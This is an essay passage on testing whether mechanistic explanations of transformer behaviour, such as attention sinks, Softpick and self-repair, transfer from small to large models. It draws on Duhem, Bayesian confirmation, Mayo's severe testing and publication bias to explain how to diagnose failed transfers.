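The noisy network is a good example for other tests to follow because it keeps the side benefit of batch normalization but removes the supposed mechanism. Gated attention has a similar side benefit: it allows higher learning rates. When Qiu and colleagues doubled the rate for a 48-layer model with 1.7 billion parameters, perplexity rose from 7.42 to 9.20 without a gate but was 7.33 with one. Normalizing each layer's output also prevented the rise, giving 7.41, and in the 7-billion-parameter experiments of Sun, Canziani and colleagues, the same normalization left the sinks in place. So the gate's effect on stability is not evidence about what sinks are for.

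Varying the strength of the intervention can also expose a wrong explanation. The Qwen team used one gate that can close fully and another that stays at least half open. Gates with lower limits of 0.1 and 0.25 would test the range between them. If heads use sinks to output almost nothing, the sink should grow steadily as the limit rises. If any non-linear gate would work equally well, the limit should have little effect on the sink.

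A predicted side effect is most useful when rival explanations give no reason to expect it. The word-swap experiment could test such a prediction for the over-mixing explanation. A gated model has almost no sink, but if the sink's function was to limit blending and the gate now does this instead, changing one word should disturb the other tokens no more than in an ungated model. If the change spread much further and the gated model still predicted text equally well, it would be very unlikely that the sink's function was to limit blending. Qiu and colleagues have released 1-billion-parameter models with and without the gate, so this test would not require training a model or removing the start marker.

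## When does a failed transfer tell us more than a successful one?

A failed transfer is stronger evidence than a successful one if the researchers carried out the intervention properly and the predicted effect would probably have occurred even if the explanation were false. A success is stronger evidence if the effect was unlikely unless the explanation was true. The common claim that failures teach us more is therefore right only when the effect was likely anyway.

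### The argument for failures

The argument that we learn more from failures has four steps:

1. If the explanation is true and the auxiliary assumptions hold, the intervention will have the predicted effect in the large model.
2. Many false explanations imply the same effect.
3. A success is compatible with all of these explanations, so it gives the tested one only weak support.
4. A failure shows that the explanation and the auxiliary assumptions can't all be true.

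The Qwen team's gate removed most of the attention sink in a 15-billion-parameter model, but several explanations of sinks can account for that, so the success may do little to decide between them. The value-state gate's failure in larger models is evidence against one explanation. If mutual reinforcement were enough to explain sinks, protecting a sink's value should have removed the sink, but most of it remained.

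The argument assumes that the prediction is certain to come true if its premises are true, but in practice an explanation usually makes an effect only probable. Zhang and colleagues did four noisy runs with different random seeds, and only two diverged, so a researcher who had correctly explained the divergence but did only one run might easily have seen her prediction fail.

### Duhem's objection

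Pierre Duhem, a French physicist and philosopher, raised a more serious objection early in the twentieth century. Physicists never derive a prediction from one hypothesis alone, because they also need assumptions about their instruments and everything else that could affect the result. A failed prediction shows that the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is false, but not which one.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* illustrates the difficulty with two planets. When Uranus did not follow the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory and questioned the assumption that there were only seven planets. They calculated where an eighth would have to be, which led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. Mercury's orbit didn't fit the theory either, so astronomers proposed another planet, Vulcan, between Mercury and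 the sun. Vulcan didn't exist, and the orbit remained unexplained until Einstein replaced Newton's theory.

A transfer test depends on auxiliary assumptions, including that the code is correct, the settings are suitable and the large model has the phenomenon. Clipped softmax removed outliers from BERT but failed in OPT, a model of almost the same size. The fault could have been in the claim that heads produce outliers in order to output nothing, or in the details of the remedy. A modified clipped softmax later worked in models of OPT's type, so the fault was probably in the details.

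Duhem thought scientists could reasonably respond to a failure in different ways. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pierre Duhem*, he contrasted a timid scientist, who protects the basic hypotheses by adding corrections, with a bolder one, who changes the hypotheses themselves. If both end up with a theory that fits the experiment, there is no logical reason to prefer either. Duhem didn't go as far as the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, who later claimed that a scientist can always save a hypothesis by changing something else.

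Scientists can't identify the faulty assumption by logic alone, but they usually have other information. Dietrich and Honenberger (2020), in *Duhem's problem revisited*, point out that this information can justify suspecting one assumption more than another. A researcher who has used the same code in ten earlier experiments has good reason to suspect something other than the code. *Corroboration and auxiliary hypotheses* (2010) makes a similar argument on behalf of Popper's philosophy, discussed below, that scientists can also judge auxiliary hypotheses by how well they have stood up to tests.

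### The calculation

Bayes' rule shows how much a result should change the probability of an explanation. If $H$ is the explanation and $E$ the predicted effect, then after a success

$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(E \mid H)\,P(H) + P(E \mid \neg H)\,P(\neg H)}$$

where $\neg H$ means that the explanation is false. The calculation for a failure is the same, with the probabilities of not seeing the effect.

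Suppose a researcher thinks her explanation has a 0.5 probability of being true before the test. The predicted effect has a probability of 0.95 if the explanation is true and 0.6 if it is false, because many rival explanations also imply it. A successful transfer raises her probability to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.6), or 0.61, and a failed one lowers it to 0.05/(0.05 + 0.4), or 0.11.

This assumes that she carried the intervention over correctly. Suppose researchers do so only 60% of the time, and that when they fail, the effect appears with a probability of 0.3 whether or not the explanation is true. The probability of the effect is then 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.3, or 0.69, if the explanation is true, and 0.48 if it is false. A success still raises her probability that the explanation is true to 0.59, but a failure lowers it only to 0.37.

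Finally, suppose she is sure of the intervention but makes a risky prediction, such as a particular effect size. Even a true explanation may get the size wrong, so the prediction has a 0.5 probability of being correct if the explanation is true. A false explanation would rarely get the size right, so the probability is then 0.05.

| Test | Chance of success if true | Chance of success if false | Probability after success | Probability after failure |
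|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe prediction, intervention certainly correct | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.11 |
| Safe prediction, intervention correct 60% of the time | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.37 |
| Risky prediction, intervention certainly correct | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.91 | 0.34 |

With the risky prediction, the success is much more informative than the failure. A simple rule tells us in advance which result will be stronger. Let $a$ be the chance of success if the explanation is true and $b$ the chance if it is false, with $a$ larger than $b$. The likelihood ratio in favour of the explanation after a success is $a/b$, and the ratio against it after a failure is $(1-b)/(1-a)$. The second ratio is larger exactly when

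$$(a-b)(a+b-1) > 0$$

which means when $a$ and $b$ add up to more than 1. They add up to 1.55 for the safe prediction, 1.17 when the intervention is unreliable and 0.55 for the risky prediction.

### Dividing the blame

Researchers can also use Bayes' rule to decide how much to doubt each assumption after a failed transfer. *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem* (Dorling, 1982) calculates how scientists should change their belief in each hypothesis when they can only test several together.

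In the example with the unreliable intervention, the probability that the explanation is true and the intervention is correct falls from 0.30 before the test to 0.04 after a failure. The failure nearly refutes the combination, which agrees with the original argument. But the probability of the explanation alone falls only from 0.50 to 0.37, while the probability that the intervention was correct falls from 0.60 to 0.33. If a manipulation check then shows that the intervention was correct, the probability of the explanation drops to 0.11.

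How a researcher divides the blame for a failed transfer between her explanation and her intervention depends heavily on what she believed beforehand. If she had started with a probability of 0.9 for her explanation, the failure would lower it only to 0.84, and she would conclude that she had probably botched the intervention. A colleague who started at 0.5 would see the same failure as a more serious problem for the explanation.

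Critics see this dependence as the method's weakness. Strevens argues in *The Bayesian treatment of auxiliary hypotheses* that the standard Bayesian solution begs the question against people who think Duhem's problem can't be solved, and he offers a different Bayesian solution. The philosopher Deborah Mayo argues that the Bayesian approach doesn't solve the problem, and that scientists solve it by testing the auxiliary assumptions separately. The example supports her on the practical point, because a manipulation check that confirmed the intervention would lower even the confident researcher's probability from 0.84 to 0.53.

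### The result and the test

Before the test, a researcher can't expect her probability to rise or to fall on average. If she expected it to rise, she should already have raised it. In symbols, with $S$ for success and $F$ for failure,

$$P(S)\left[P(H \mid S) - P(H)\right] = P(F)\left[P(H) - P(H \mid F)\right]$$

The safe prediction has a 0.775 probability of success, which would raise her probability by 0.113, and a 0.225 probability of failure, which would lower it by 0.389. Multiplying each change by the probability of its outcome gives 0.0875 in both cases, so a failure changes her probability more because it is rarer.

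"More informative" therefore describes a single result, not the whole test. To compare tests, we can average how far the two results move her probability, in either direction. The average is 0.175 for the safe prediction, 0.105 when the intervention is unreliable and 0.225 for the risky prediction. The risky test is the best of the three, even though its more likely result is a failure that lowers her probability only to 0.34.

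Some of the strongest evidence from large models comes from risky predictions that succeeded. Wortsman and colleagues forecast the largest attention logit in a 4.8-billion-parameter model, a number they would have had little reason to expect from an explanation unrelated to growing logits. Arora and colleagues predicted that added attention would help mainly on recall tokens. A general improvement would have been unlikely to produce that pattern.

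### Severe tests

The philosopher Karl Popper argued that a hypothesis gains credit only by surviving serious attempts to refute it. He valued precise predictions because they are easier to refute. *A Bayesian perspective on severity* (van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers, 2022) illustrates this with an example from the psychologist Paul Meehl. One theory predicts that it will rain on three days next month, and another predicts rain on the third, fourth and seventh. In a 30-day month, the first prediction allows 4,060 combinations of rainy days and the second allows only one, so most people would be much more impressed if the second came true.

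Mayo (2025), in *Severe Testing*, builds on Popper but considers his account of severity incomplete. On her account, data support a hypothesis only if they agree with it and the hypothesis would probably have done worse on the test if it were false. If the explanation in the example is false, the safe prediction fails 40% of the time and the risky one 95% of the time. Only the risky prediction is a severe test, so Mayo's criterion gives the same result as the Bayesian calculation on this point.

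Mayo uses evidence to judge how thoroughly a test has probed a claim, not how probable the claim is. Her measure needs no prior probability, but it depends on how the researcher chose what to test and when to stop. Suppose a laboratory compares two versions of a model and keeps adding runs until their average losses differ by two standard errors. It will eventually get such a difference even if the versions are equally good, and Mayo counts this against the result. In the Bayesian tests she criticises, the same data provide the same evidence whether or not the laboratory planned the number of runs in advance.

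Mayo's other objection concerns rivals that the comparison leaves out. Seeing one white swan overwhelmingly favours "90% of swans are white" over "all swans are black", but it hardly shows that the proportion is 90% rather than 30%. A researcher can similarly overrate her evidence if she compares her explanation with a single weak rival. Suppose her explanation gives the effect a probability of 0.95 and the rival gives it 0.05. Success then seems to favour her explanation by 19 to 1. If the probability over all rivals is really 0.6, the correct ratio is about 1.6 to 1. Nobody can calculate that 0.6 exactly, because it includes explanations that nobody has thought of yet.

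van Dongen and colleagues reply that Bayesians can take severity into account when they design an experiment. They judge a planned test by how strong its evidence will be on average, measured by the logarithm of the likelihood ratio without its sign. In natural logarithms, this gives 0.82 for the safe prediction, 0.43 for the unreliable intervention and 1.10 for the risky prediction.

A precise hypothesis can also make up for a small sample. In an invented trial of two treatments, the vague hypothesis is only that one treatment succeeds less than half the time and the other more than half. The precise hypothesis is that the rates are 20% to 30% and 70% to 80%. When the results fit both, data from four patients per treatment support the precise hypothesis more strongly than data from 20 support the vague one, with likelihood ratios of 4.37 and 3.89 against a model that allows any rates. This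 matters for transfer tests because few groups can afford more than one or two large runs. But support for the precise hypothesis disappears quickly when the results fall outside its range.

In turn, van Dongen and colleagues criticise Mayo for ignoring what is normal. In one of her examples, a plant normally discharges water at about 150 degrees Fahrenheit, and 153 would be an emergency. If the measurements average 152 with a standard error of 1, the claim that the true temperature is above 153 has a severity of only 0.16 by her measure. They object that the severity would be the same if the normal temperature were 100, when a reading of 152 should cause alarm. But a different claim, that the water is above 150 degrees, can justify that alarm. It has a severity of more than 0.97 in both cases, so the disagreement is partly about which claim to test.

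Writing the prediction down beforehand prevents some of the selection that worries Mayo, but it may not make the test's severity easy to judge. Rubin (2025) argues that if researchers may depart from their plan to fix problems they find in the data, nobody knows how often the whole procedure would go wrong. This is a reason to list the permitted changes in the plan for a large training run.

### The extrapolator's circle

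Some critics doubt that small models can be useful at all. Researchers study a small model because they can't easily study the large one. To trust what they find, they need to know that the large model works the same way, but if they knew that, they wouldn't need the small one. Philosophers call this the extrapolator's circle. *Extrapolation of causal effects* (Khosrowi, 2019) credits the problem to LaFollette and Shanks, who described it in 1996, and to Daniel Steel, who proposed a solution in 2008.

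Steel's solution is to compare the two systems only at the stages where they are most likely to differ. Trott, in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, explains Steel's main example, aflatoxin, a poison from mould that causes cancer in rats but apparently not in mice. People exposed to aflatoxin had more liver cancer, but many of them also had hepatitis B, which causes the same cancer. Researchers couldn't deliberately expose people to the poison, so they compared how rats, mice and humans break it down. The early steps were similar in all three. In a later step, mice made the poison harmless very effectively, while rats and humans did not. Researchers could therefore conclude that rats were the better model for humans without tracing the whole process in people.

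Comparing the small and large systems at a late stage works best if every effect of the cause has to pass through that stage. If the two systems respond alike there, any differences at earlier stages don't matter.

In one respect, Steel's method suits neural networks better than animals, because researchers can measure every activation in a model whose parameters they have. Guo and colleagues tracked attention, value norms and residual norms during training to compare their toy model with OLMo-7B. But networks often lack a convenient bottleneck. The residual stream carries information past every layer, and the same information can exist in several places. Yudin removed the circles that Llama used for counting from eight layers at once, and the model still answered many questions correctly. Finding the same circle in a small and a large model therefore doesn't show that the large model depends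 on it.

Khosrowi points to another limit. Steel's example concerns what caused cancer in people who had already eaten aflatoxin. Predicting the effects of a new intervention is harder. Suppose bed nets reduce malaria in one region, and officials want to know whether they would in another, where people might use the nets for fishing. If nobody there has ever had a net, existing data can't show what people would do with one. Similarly, measurements of an ordinary OLMo can't show what training would produce if ReLU replaced softmax.

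An intervention may also change the system so much that an accurate description of the old system no longer applies. Trott recounts Steel's example of an irrigation project that allowed a Malaysian village two rice harvests a year. Landowners then replaced field workers with machines to harvest quickly, and the poorest villagers lost wages. Networks can reorganise in a similar way when researchers train them with a remedy. With PreAffine, for example, the large values moved from the residual stream into the normalization step.

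A partial experiment can help. Khosrowi suggests testing the insecticide on mosquitoes from the new region before giving anyone a net. Bondarenko and colleagues did something comparable when they added gates to an existing OPT model. This took much less compute than training a new model, but it couldn't show what would happen if the model were trained with gates from the start.

Ablation and steering need no retraining, so researchers can often try them directly in the large model. The small model then has the more modest use of suggesting what to try. Llama-3-8B has 1,024 attention heads and more than 500,000 pairs of heads. If researchers know from a two-layer model that one head copies information about the previous token and another uses it, they can look for that kind of pair instead of testing all of them.

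Once researchers have tried an intervention on a large model, they no longer need the small model to predict its effect there. The transfer test is useful for predicting effects in models that nobody has trained yet. If an explanation from a 10-million-parameter model makes accurate predictions at 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, researchers have some reason to trust it at 70 billion.

### Why few failures are published

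Researchers may undervalue failed transfers because they rarely read about them. In *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, McGreivy and Hakim (2024) reviewed research that uses machine learning to solve equations for fluids and similar systems. Of 232 abstracts that mentioned experimental results, 220 mentioned only positive results, 12 mentioned both positive and negative results, and none mentioned only negative results. They also found that some methods that had succeeded on one equation did worse when other researchers changed the settings or the equation, and that some results did not reproduce even under nearly identical conditions.

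Much of this high success rate comes from weak comparisons rather than good methods. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) reports that McGreivy and Hakim examined 82 articles more closely. Of these, 93% claimed to beat traditional methods, and 79% of those claims relied on a weak baseline.

The same 2026 paper cites a study in which 96% of 152 ordinary psychology papers reported positive results, compared with 44% of 71 registered reports, which journals agree to publish whatever the outcome. Selective publication may not explain the whole difference, because researchers may choose registered reports for riskier hypotheses. Neither set of figures concerns transfer tests in language models, where the extent of the problem could differ.

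*HARK Side of Deep Learning* (2019) argues that when negative results go unpublished, it is harder to establish what caused the positive ones. The Softpick paper is an exception, because it reports the method's poor results at 1.8 billion parameters as well as its success in removing sinks. *Position: Embracing Negative Results in Machine Learning* (2024) welcomes "I Can't Believe It's Not Better!", a machine learning workshop for unexpected negative results, but considers it insufficient.

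Editors have some reason to be cautious about failures, since a failed transfer without a manipulation check may show little more than a faulty intervention. But omitting failures can badly mislead readers. Suppose a group derives three interventions from one explanation, each with the chances of success given above for a safe prediction. One works, two fail, and the group publishes only the success. A reader who thinks it was the only test raises her probability for the explanation from 0.5 to 0.61. If the three results are independent, seeing all of them would have lowered it to about 0.02.

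A reader may suspect that the group tried three interventions and reported whatever worked. Even if the explanation were false, at least one of the three would succeed with a probability of 0.94, so the published success should raise her probability that the explanation is true only to 0.52. If the group had made risky predictions instead, the same suspicion would reduce her probability after a success only from 0.91 to 0.86.

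## How can one find out why a transfer failed?

A failed transfer doesn't show which assumption is wrong, as Duhem pointed out, but a researcher can test her assumptions one at a time. Suppose the bracket researcher's factor lowers the share of brackets left open at 400 tokens from 12% to 11%, when she had predicted about 2%. This table lists seven checks in the order she should make them.

| Check | What she measures | Result that would reveal a problem |
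|---|---|---|
| Did the intervention reach its target? | Attention weight on the bracket at 400 tokens | It is still about 0.27 instead of 0.89 |
| Was the large model tuned for it? | Open brackets at several learning rates, with and without the factor | Another learning rate brings the share close to 2% |
| Does the metric mean the same at both sizes? | A sample of the "open" brackets, read by hand | Most are in programs that hit the length limit |
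| Does the large model use the same mechanism? | Open brackets at 40 tokens after ablating the matching head | They don't increase |
| Do other components compensate? | The same ablation with all later heads held at their original outputs | Open brackets now increase, so the head matters after all |
| Does a new cost appear with size? | Other coding errors, and the loss on prose | Both rise with the factor, but only in the large model |
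| Was the explanation right in the small model? | The original experiment with new seeds and a constant factor | The constant works just as well |

The order matters because most of the checks rely on earlier ones. For example, if a bug left the attention weights unchanged, the run provides no evidence about the large model's mechanism. The last check takes little enough effort to do at any time.

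### Did the intervention reach its target?

A remedy usually has an obvious target to measure, such as the attention weight on the bracket. An ablation also needs to be checked, because its effect can depend on how the component is switched off. Researchers may set the component's output to zero, replace it with its average, or insert the output from another text. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) shows that these methods can remove very different amounts of a signal.

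They used pairs of statements, one true and one false, that differ in a single detail. Let $a$ be a neuron's activation on one statement and $a'$ its activation on the partner. An ablation that sets the activation to $v$ has the dose

$$\lambda = \frac{2(m-v)}{a'-a}, \qquad m = \frac{a+a'}{2}$$

A dose of 1 changes nothing, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 reverses it. Suppose a neuron's activation is 6 on the true statement and 2 on the false one. Setting it to 4, halfway between them, gives a dose of 0 and removes the signal. Setting it to zero on the true statement gives a dose of −2, which signals "false" twice as strongly as the false statement does. A researcher who zeroes a neuron in a small and a large model may therefore remove the signal in one and reverse it in the other.

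Zeroing one component can also rescale the contributions of the others. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, explain that a head's output often points partly in the same direction as the rest of the residual stream, so removing it shortens the vector. The final normalization step then divides by a smaller number, which raises the remaining logits. They tested this on the tokens where one head of a 160-million-parameter model contributed most. Zeroing the head had this effect on all of those tokens, and replacing its output with its output from other text had the same effect on 91% of them.

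Removing the same number of heads from two models isn't the same intervention, because the ten strongest heads contribute different amounts in different models. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) therefore compared models after removing about the same total contribution from each. If the contributions removed in a test differ, the researcher should match them and repeat the test before looking for another cause.

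### Settings and metrics

Nobody has fully checked whether tuning explains Softpick's failed transfer. Zuhri and colleagues used the same settings for Softpick and softmax at 1.8 billion parameters, and ran a wider range of experiments instead of searching for better settings. Each run took about 116 hours on eight H100 processors, so trying five learning rates each for Softpick and softmax would take about 48 days on the same machine. If the loss gap of 0.12 disappeared when each ran at its own best rate, the settings caused the gap. The learning rate could not be the main cause if most of the gap remained.

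The threshold used in a metric can also affect how much the results appear to change with model size. With a threshold of 0.3, the sink rate of the softmax models fell from 63.4% at 340 million parameters to 15.0% at 1.8 billion. With a threshold of 0.2, it fell only from 68.3% to 41.7%. More than a quarter of the larger model's heads lie between the two thresholds, so much of the apparent decline depends on which threshold is used.

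The count of dead heads, which output almost nothing for nearly all tokens, is more robust. Loosening the threshold for "almost nothing" by a factor of 10,000 raised their share from 9.1% to 22.7% in the smaller Softpick model and from 20.9% to 50.4% in the larger one. The larger model had a little over twice the share at both thresholds. Trying several thresholds takes little effort, and if whether a transfer counts as successful depends on the threshold, the researcher should question the metric before the explanation.

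### The same sink by another route

A transfer may fail because the large model produces the same phenomenon by a different mechanism. For example, in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026) found that the mechanism behind the attention sink in the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 depends on parts that many other models don't have.

GPT-2 adds a learned vector to each token to mark its position. Each head also adds a fixed vector, the query bias $b_Q$, to every query. The score that any token gives to token $j$ therefore includes the term

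$$\Delta_j = b_Q\,(x_j W_K)^{\top}$$

where $x_j$ is token $j$'s vector and $W_K$ the matrix that computes keys. This term is the same whichever token is attending, so a token with a large $\Delta_j$ attracts attention from everywhere. The first feed-forward layer turns the first token's position vector into extreme values in three channels. In almost every layer, the query bias and the key matrix together give large weights to these same channels. The first token then gets a high score whatever word it is.

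Ran-Milo and his co-authors tested this on 300 passages of 40 tokens, taken from film reviews, mathematics problems and code. They measured how much attention the tokens in the second half of each passage gave to the first position, averaged over layers 4 to 11 of 12. Their count of ten interventions includes the unmodified model.

| Change to GPT-2 | Attention to the first position | Share of the original |
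|---|---|---|
| None | 0.563 | 100% |
| Query bias set to zero | 0.251 | 44.7% |
| First position vector replaced with the second | 0.017 | 3.0% |
| Processed position signals of the first two tokens swapped | 0.035 | 6.2% |
| All position vectors removed | 0.099 | 17.5% |
| All feed-forward layers skipped | 0.283 | 50.3% |
| Key weights for the three extreme channels set to zero | 0.367 | 65.2% |
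| Control: unprocessed position vectors swapped at the same point | 0.557 | 99.0% |
| Control: first token's word vector set to zero | 0.561 | 99.7% |
| Control: key weights for three random channels set to zero | 0.563 | 100.0% |

The controls rule out the main alternative explanations. The first word's identity hardly affects the sink, and neither does its unprocessed position vector. Zeroing key weights weakens the sink only when those weights belong to the extreme channels. But 44.7% of the sink remains without the query bias, so Ran-Milo and colleagues conclude that other components contribute too.

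They argue that a model can lack any one of these components and still have a sink. Many architectures have no query bias, and other researchers have found sinks in transformers without feed-forward layers and in transformers without position vectors. They base this argument on published results rather than new experiments, and they give no example of a model that lacks the special structure in the key matrix. They also did not test larger models, where they think the mechanism could grow stronger, split into several pathways or be replaced by another.

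Removing a component from a trained model can suppress an effect even when training without that component doesn't prevent it. Removing the position vectors from the trained GPT-2 eliminated more than four fifths of its sink, yet models trained without them still form sinks. A model trained without the vectors can learn another way to form a sink, whereas the ablated model gets no further training.

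Whether two models share a mechanism also depends on how much detail the explanation includes. A remedy that deletes the query bias can't do anything in a model without one. But Ran-Milo and colleagues note that some of the parameters that compute queries could produce a constant part that does the same job. Gu and colleagues found a bias towards the first token's key in LLaMA-style models, which would fit this. A researcher should therefore repeat the small model's interventions and their controls in the large one, and look both for the same components and for different ones that do the same job. If she finds only different ones, her general explanation may still hold, but she has to derive a new remedy.

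### Do other components compensate?

An ablation can leave a behaviour almost intact because other components make up for the loss. Researchers call this self-repair. To measure it, they compare the logit of the right answer before and after the ablation with the head's direct effect, which is what the head's own output adds to that logit:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

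If a head adds 0.5 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, which means the rest of the network has made up for 60% of the head's contribution.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, removed whole attention layers from a 7-billion-parameter model while it completed 1,209 factual statements. When they removed a middle layer, later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit. Some of this recovery came from a later attention layer that contributed more than usual. The rest came from late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the logit of the most likely answer but lowered it less after the removal.

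That 70% does not hold in general. When Rushing and Nanda removed single heads from models of several families on ordinary text, the restored share varied greatly from head to head and token to token. Sometimes the model did better without the head. On average, the change in the final normalization step alone made up for roughly 30% of a head's direct effect, though they regard this figure as a rough indication. They also note informally that models don't seem to compensate for removed induction heads, which makes compensation a less likely reason for the small effect of removing these heads in Yin and Steinhardt's experiments.

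Later studies used a task in which the model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, describe three heads in the smallest GPT-2 that help to write the right name. Ablating all three changes the model's 2.57-logit preference for "Mary" over "John" by only 0.28 logits, because eight backup heads compensate. To find the backups, Gong and colleagues ablate every other head twice, once in the intact model and once with the three main heads already ablated, and look for the heads whose effect grows most. This method scored 0.94 at identifying the known backups, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best method that used only the intact model scored 0.67.

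Ahmad and colleagues doubt that compensation comes from reserve components that switch on when the main signal is lost. They think some components act as counterweights that always oppose the signal, so removing the signal also removes their opposition. They tested this by varying the signal's strength. A reserve should do nothing until the signal is weak enough, while a counterweight should respond linearly throughout. In four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, 68 of the 81 components they could test had a reliable slope, and 52 of those were counterweights. Straight lines fitted at three signal strengths also predicted the response at other strengths fairly well. They had chosen the components for their connection with words such as "true" and "false", so counterweights may be less common among other components.

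A counterweight is already active in the intact model, so a researcher can look for it before ablating anything.

Gupta and colleagues measured compensation on the same naming task in six models trained on the same data. They removed heads that retrieve the name until the total direct contribution fell by about 0.8 logits. In this table, a negative fall means that the model's preference for the right name increased. For the last column, they prevented the main compensating heads from responding to the removal.

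| Parameters | Contribution removed | Fall in preference | Share restored | Fall with compensating heads fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 108% | 0.73 |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | 128% | 0.82 |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | −0.03 | 104% | 0.46 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 46% | 1.77 |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 32% | 0.91 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 32% | 1.02 |

Someone who ablated these heads in the 410-million-parameter model would conclude that they hardly matter and predict that they could be removed safely at 12 billion. That prediction would fail because other heads compensated for the ablation in the small model, which hid the ablated heads' role. Holding the compensating heads fixed reveals that role at both sizes. If an ablation still has no effect when they are held fixed, the component probably doesn't matter for the task.

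### Why Softpick costs more at 1.8 billion parameters

A remedy can also work as intended but cause new harm in the larger model. Softpick, for example, removed the sinks but raised the loss. Zuhri and colleagues propose two hypotheses about this increase.

One problem is underscoring, in which useful tokens get too little weight in long texts. As a token's score becomes more negative, its contribution to the denominator approaches one in Softpick but zero in softmax. Suppose one useful token has a score of 3 and every other token has a score of −10.

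| Number of other tokens | Useful token's weight, softmax | Useful token's weight, Softpick |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.000 | 0.160 |
| 1,000 | 0.998 | 0.019 |
| 4,000 | 0.991 | 0.005 |

A head can avoid this by giving useless tokens scores close to zero or by raising the useful token's score above 8, but it has to learn to do so.

The evidence for underscoring is thin. Softpick heads that attend to single tokens did assign smaller weights. But when models had to find a passkey in texts of about 900 to 4,200 tokens, Softpick's accuracy was between 6 points lower and 2 points higher than softmax's, with no steady decline as texts got longer. These tests apparently used only the smaller models. Multiplying the scores by a factor that grows with the logarithm of text length, much as the bracket researcher does, should counteract underscoring. It didn't improve retrieval overall and raised Wikitext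 perplexity from 24.4 to 25.1.

Underscoring also doesn't readily explain why size matters. Both models were trained on texts of up to 4,096 tokens, and the larger one gave zero weight to a smaller share of tokens (95.6% compared with 99.3%).

The other hypothesis is that dead heads waste capacity. Their share was highest after the first 10,000 training steps, at 17.2% in the smaller model and 42.9% in the larger one, and then fell by about half in both. When Zuhri and colleagues removed the dead heads from the finished models, Wikitext perplexity rose from 26.5 to 65.4 in the smaller model but only from 20.9 to 21.5 in the larger one. These heads therefore contribute a lot to the smaller model on the few tokens where they are active, but very little to the larger one.

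This fits the hypothesis better than any of the evidence for underscoring does. But ordinary softmax models also have heads that are dormant most of the time, and Zuhri and colleagues don't report a comparable count for them. So we can't tell whether the larger Softpick model has fewer useful heads than its softmax counterpart.

Comparing the existing models' loss at each position could give a first hint without new training. If underscoring is the cause, the loss gap between Softpick and softmax should be small near the start of a text and grow with position. Dead heads should cause a gap at early positions too.

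To separate the hypotheses properly, one could train the 1.8-billion-parameter pair again on the same number of tokens, but in texts of 512 tokens instead of 4,096. If the gap fell far below 0.12 while about a fifth of the heads stayed dead, underscoring would be the main cause. If neither the gap nor the share of dead heads changed much, underscoring would be unlikely and dead heads would remain a good candidate. If both fell, the result would be inconclusive, since shorter texts might have revived the heads. One could then train the original pair for longer. Dead heads were still becoming rarer when training stopped, so if they cause the gap, it should narrow as more of them revive.

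### Was the explanation right in the small model?

Sometimes a transfer fails because the explanation was already wrong or incomplete for the small model, not because of anything about the large one. The researcher may have tested the explanation on a task that happened to suit it, or may not have ruled out a rival explanation.

The value-state gate removed the sink in a toy model but apparently not in larger ones. This may be because the toy task's stable character frequencies left its heads with little use for a sink. One way to check would be to train a small model with the gate on Ran-Milo's trigger-conditional task, which has random content and so avoids this problem. This would take little computing. If the sink formed despite the gate, the explanation was already incomplete for small models, and size had little to do with the failure. If no sink formed, the difference between small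 and large models would still need to be explained.

### Finding the size at which it fails

The checks are easier to interpret on a series of models of increasing size, because the researcher can see which measurement changes first. But the two Softpick pairs differ in both size and training recipe, so she should begin by separating the two. Training the 340-million-parameter pair with the larger pair's learning rate and 58 tokens per parameter instead of 153 would show whether the loss gap appears without an increase in size. This would take much less compute than another run at 1.8 billion parameters.

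If the gap doesn't appear, she can try a size about halfway between the two sizes on a logarithmic scale, here 780 million parameters. Either result halves the range left to search. At each size she should measure every step of the explanation, not just the final outcome. For Softpick, that means the sink rate, the dead heads, the weights on useful tokens and the loss.

Gupta and colleagues measured two sources of compensation separately, which helps narrow down why the restored share fell from 104% at 1.4 billion parameters to 46% at 2.8 billion. The first source was a pair of heads that normally suppress the correct name and do so less after the ablation. The loss remaining after their response was similar from 1 billion to 12 billion parameters, so they can't explain the sudden drop. The second was the combined response of the other attention heads, which made up for nearly all of the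 remaining loss in the three smaller models but only about a tenth of it from 2.8 billion upwards. These other heads are therefore the first place to look for the cause.

A gradual decline as the models get larger would instead suggest that the cause is a quantity that grows with model size, and the researcher could plot the candidate quantities against how badly the transfer failed. In either case, one model per size is weak evidence. A sudden change between two neighbouring sizes might be a peculiarity of one training run. The six models were also trained on the same number of tokens, so the larger ones had fewer tokens per parameter.

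### When a repair becomes an excuse

After each failure, a researcher can add an assumption that saves her explanation, and with enough added assumptions the explanation will fit any result. In 1970, the philosopher Imre Lakatos proposed a criterion for telling a good repair from an excuse. The repaired theory must predict something the old version did not, and at least some of its new predictions must come true. He called a series of repairs progressive if it meets this standard and degenerating if it only accommodates known failures. Astronomers proposed two unseen planets, Neptune and Vulcan, to save Newton's theory. Both proposals made new predictions, but only Neptune was found.

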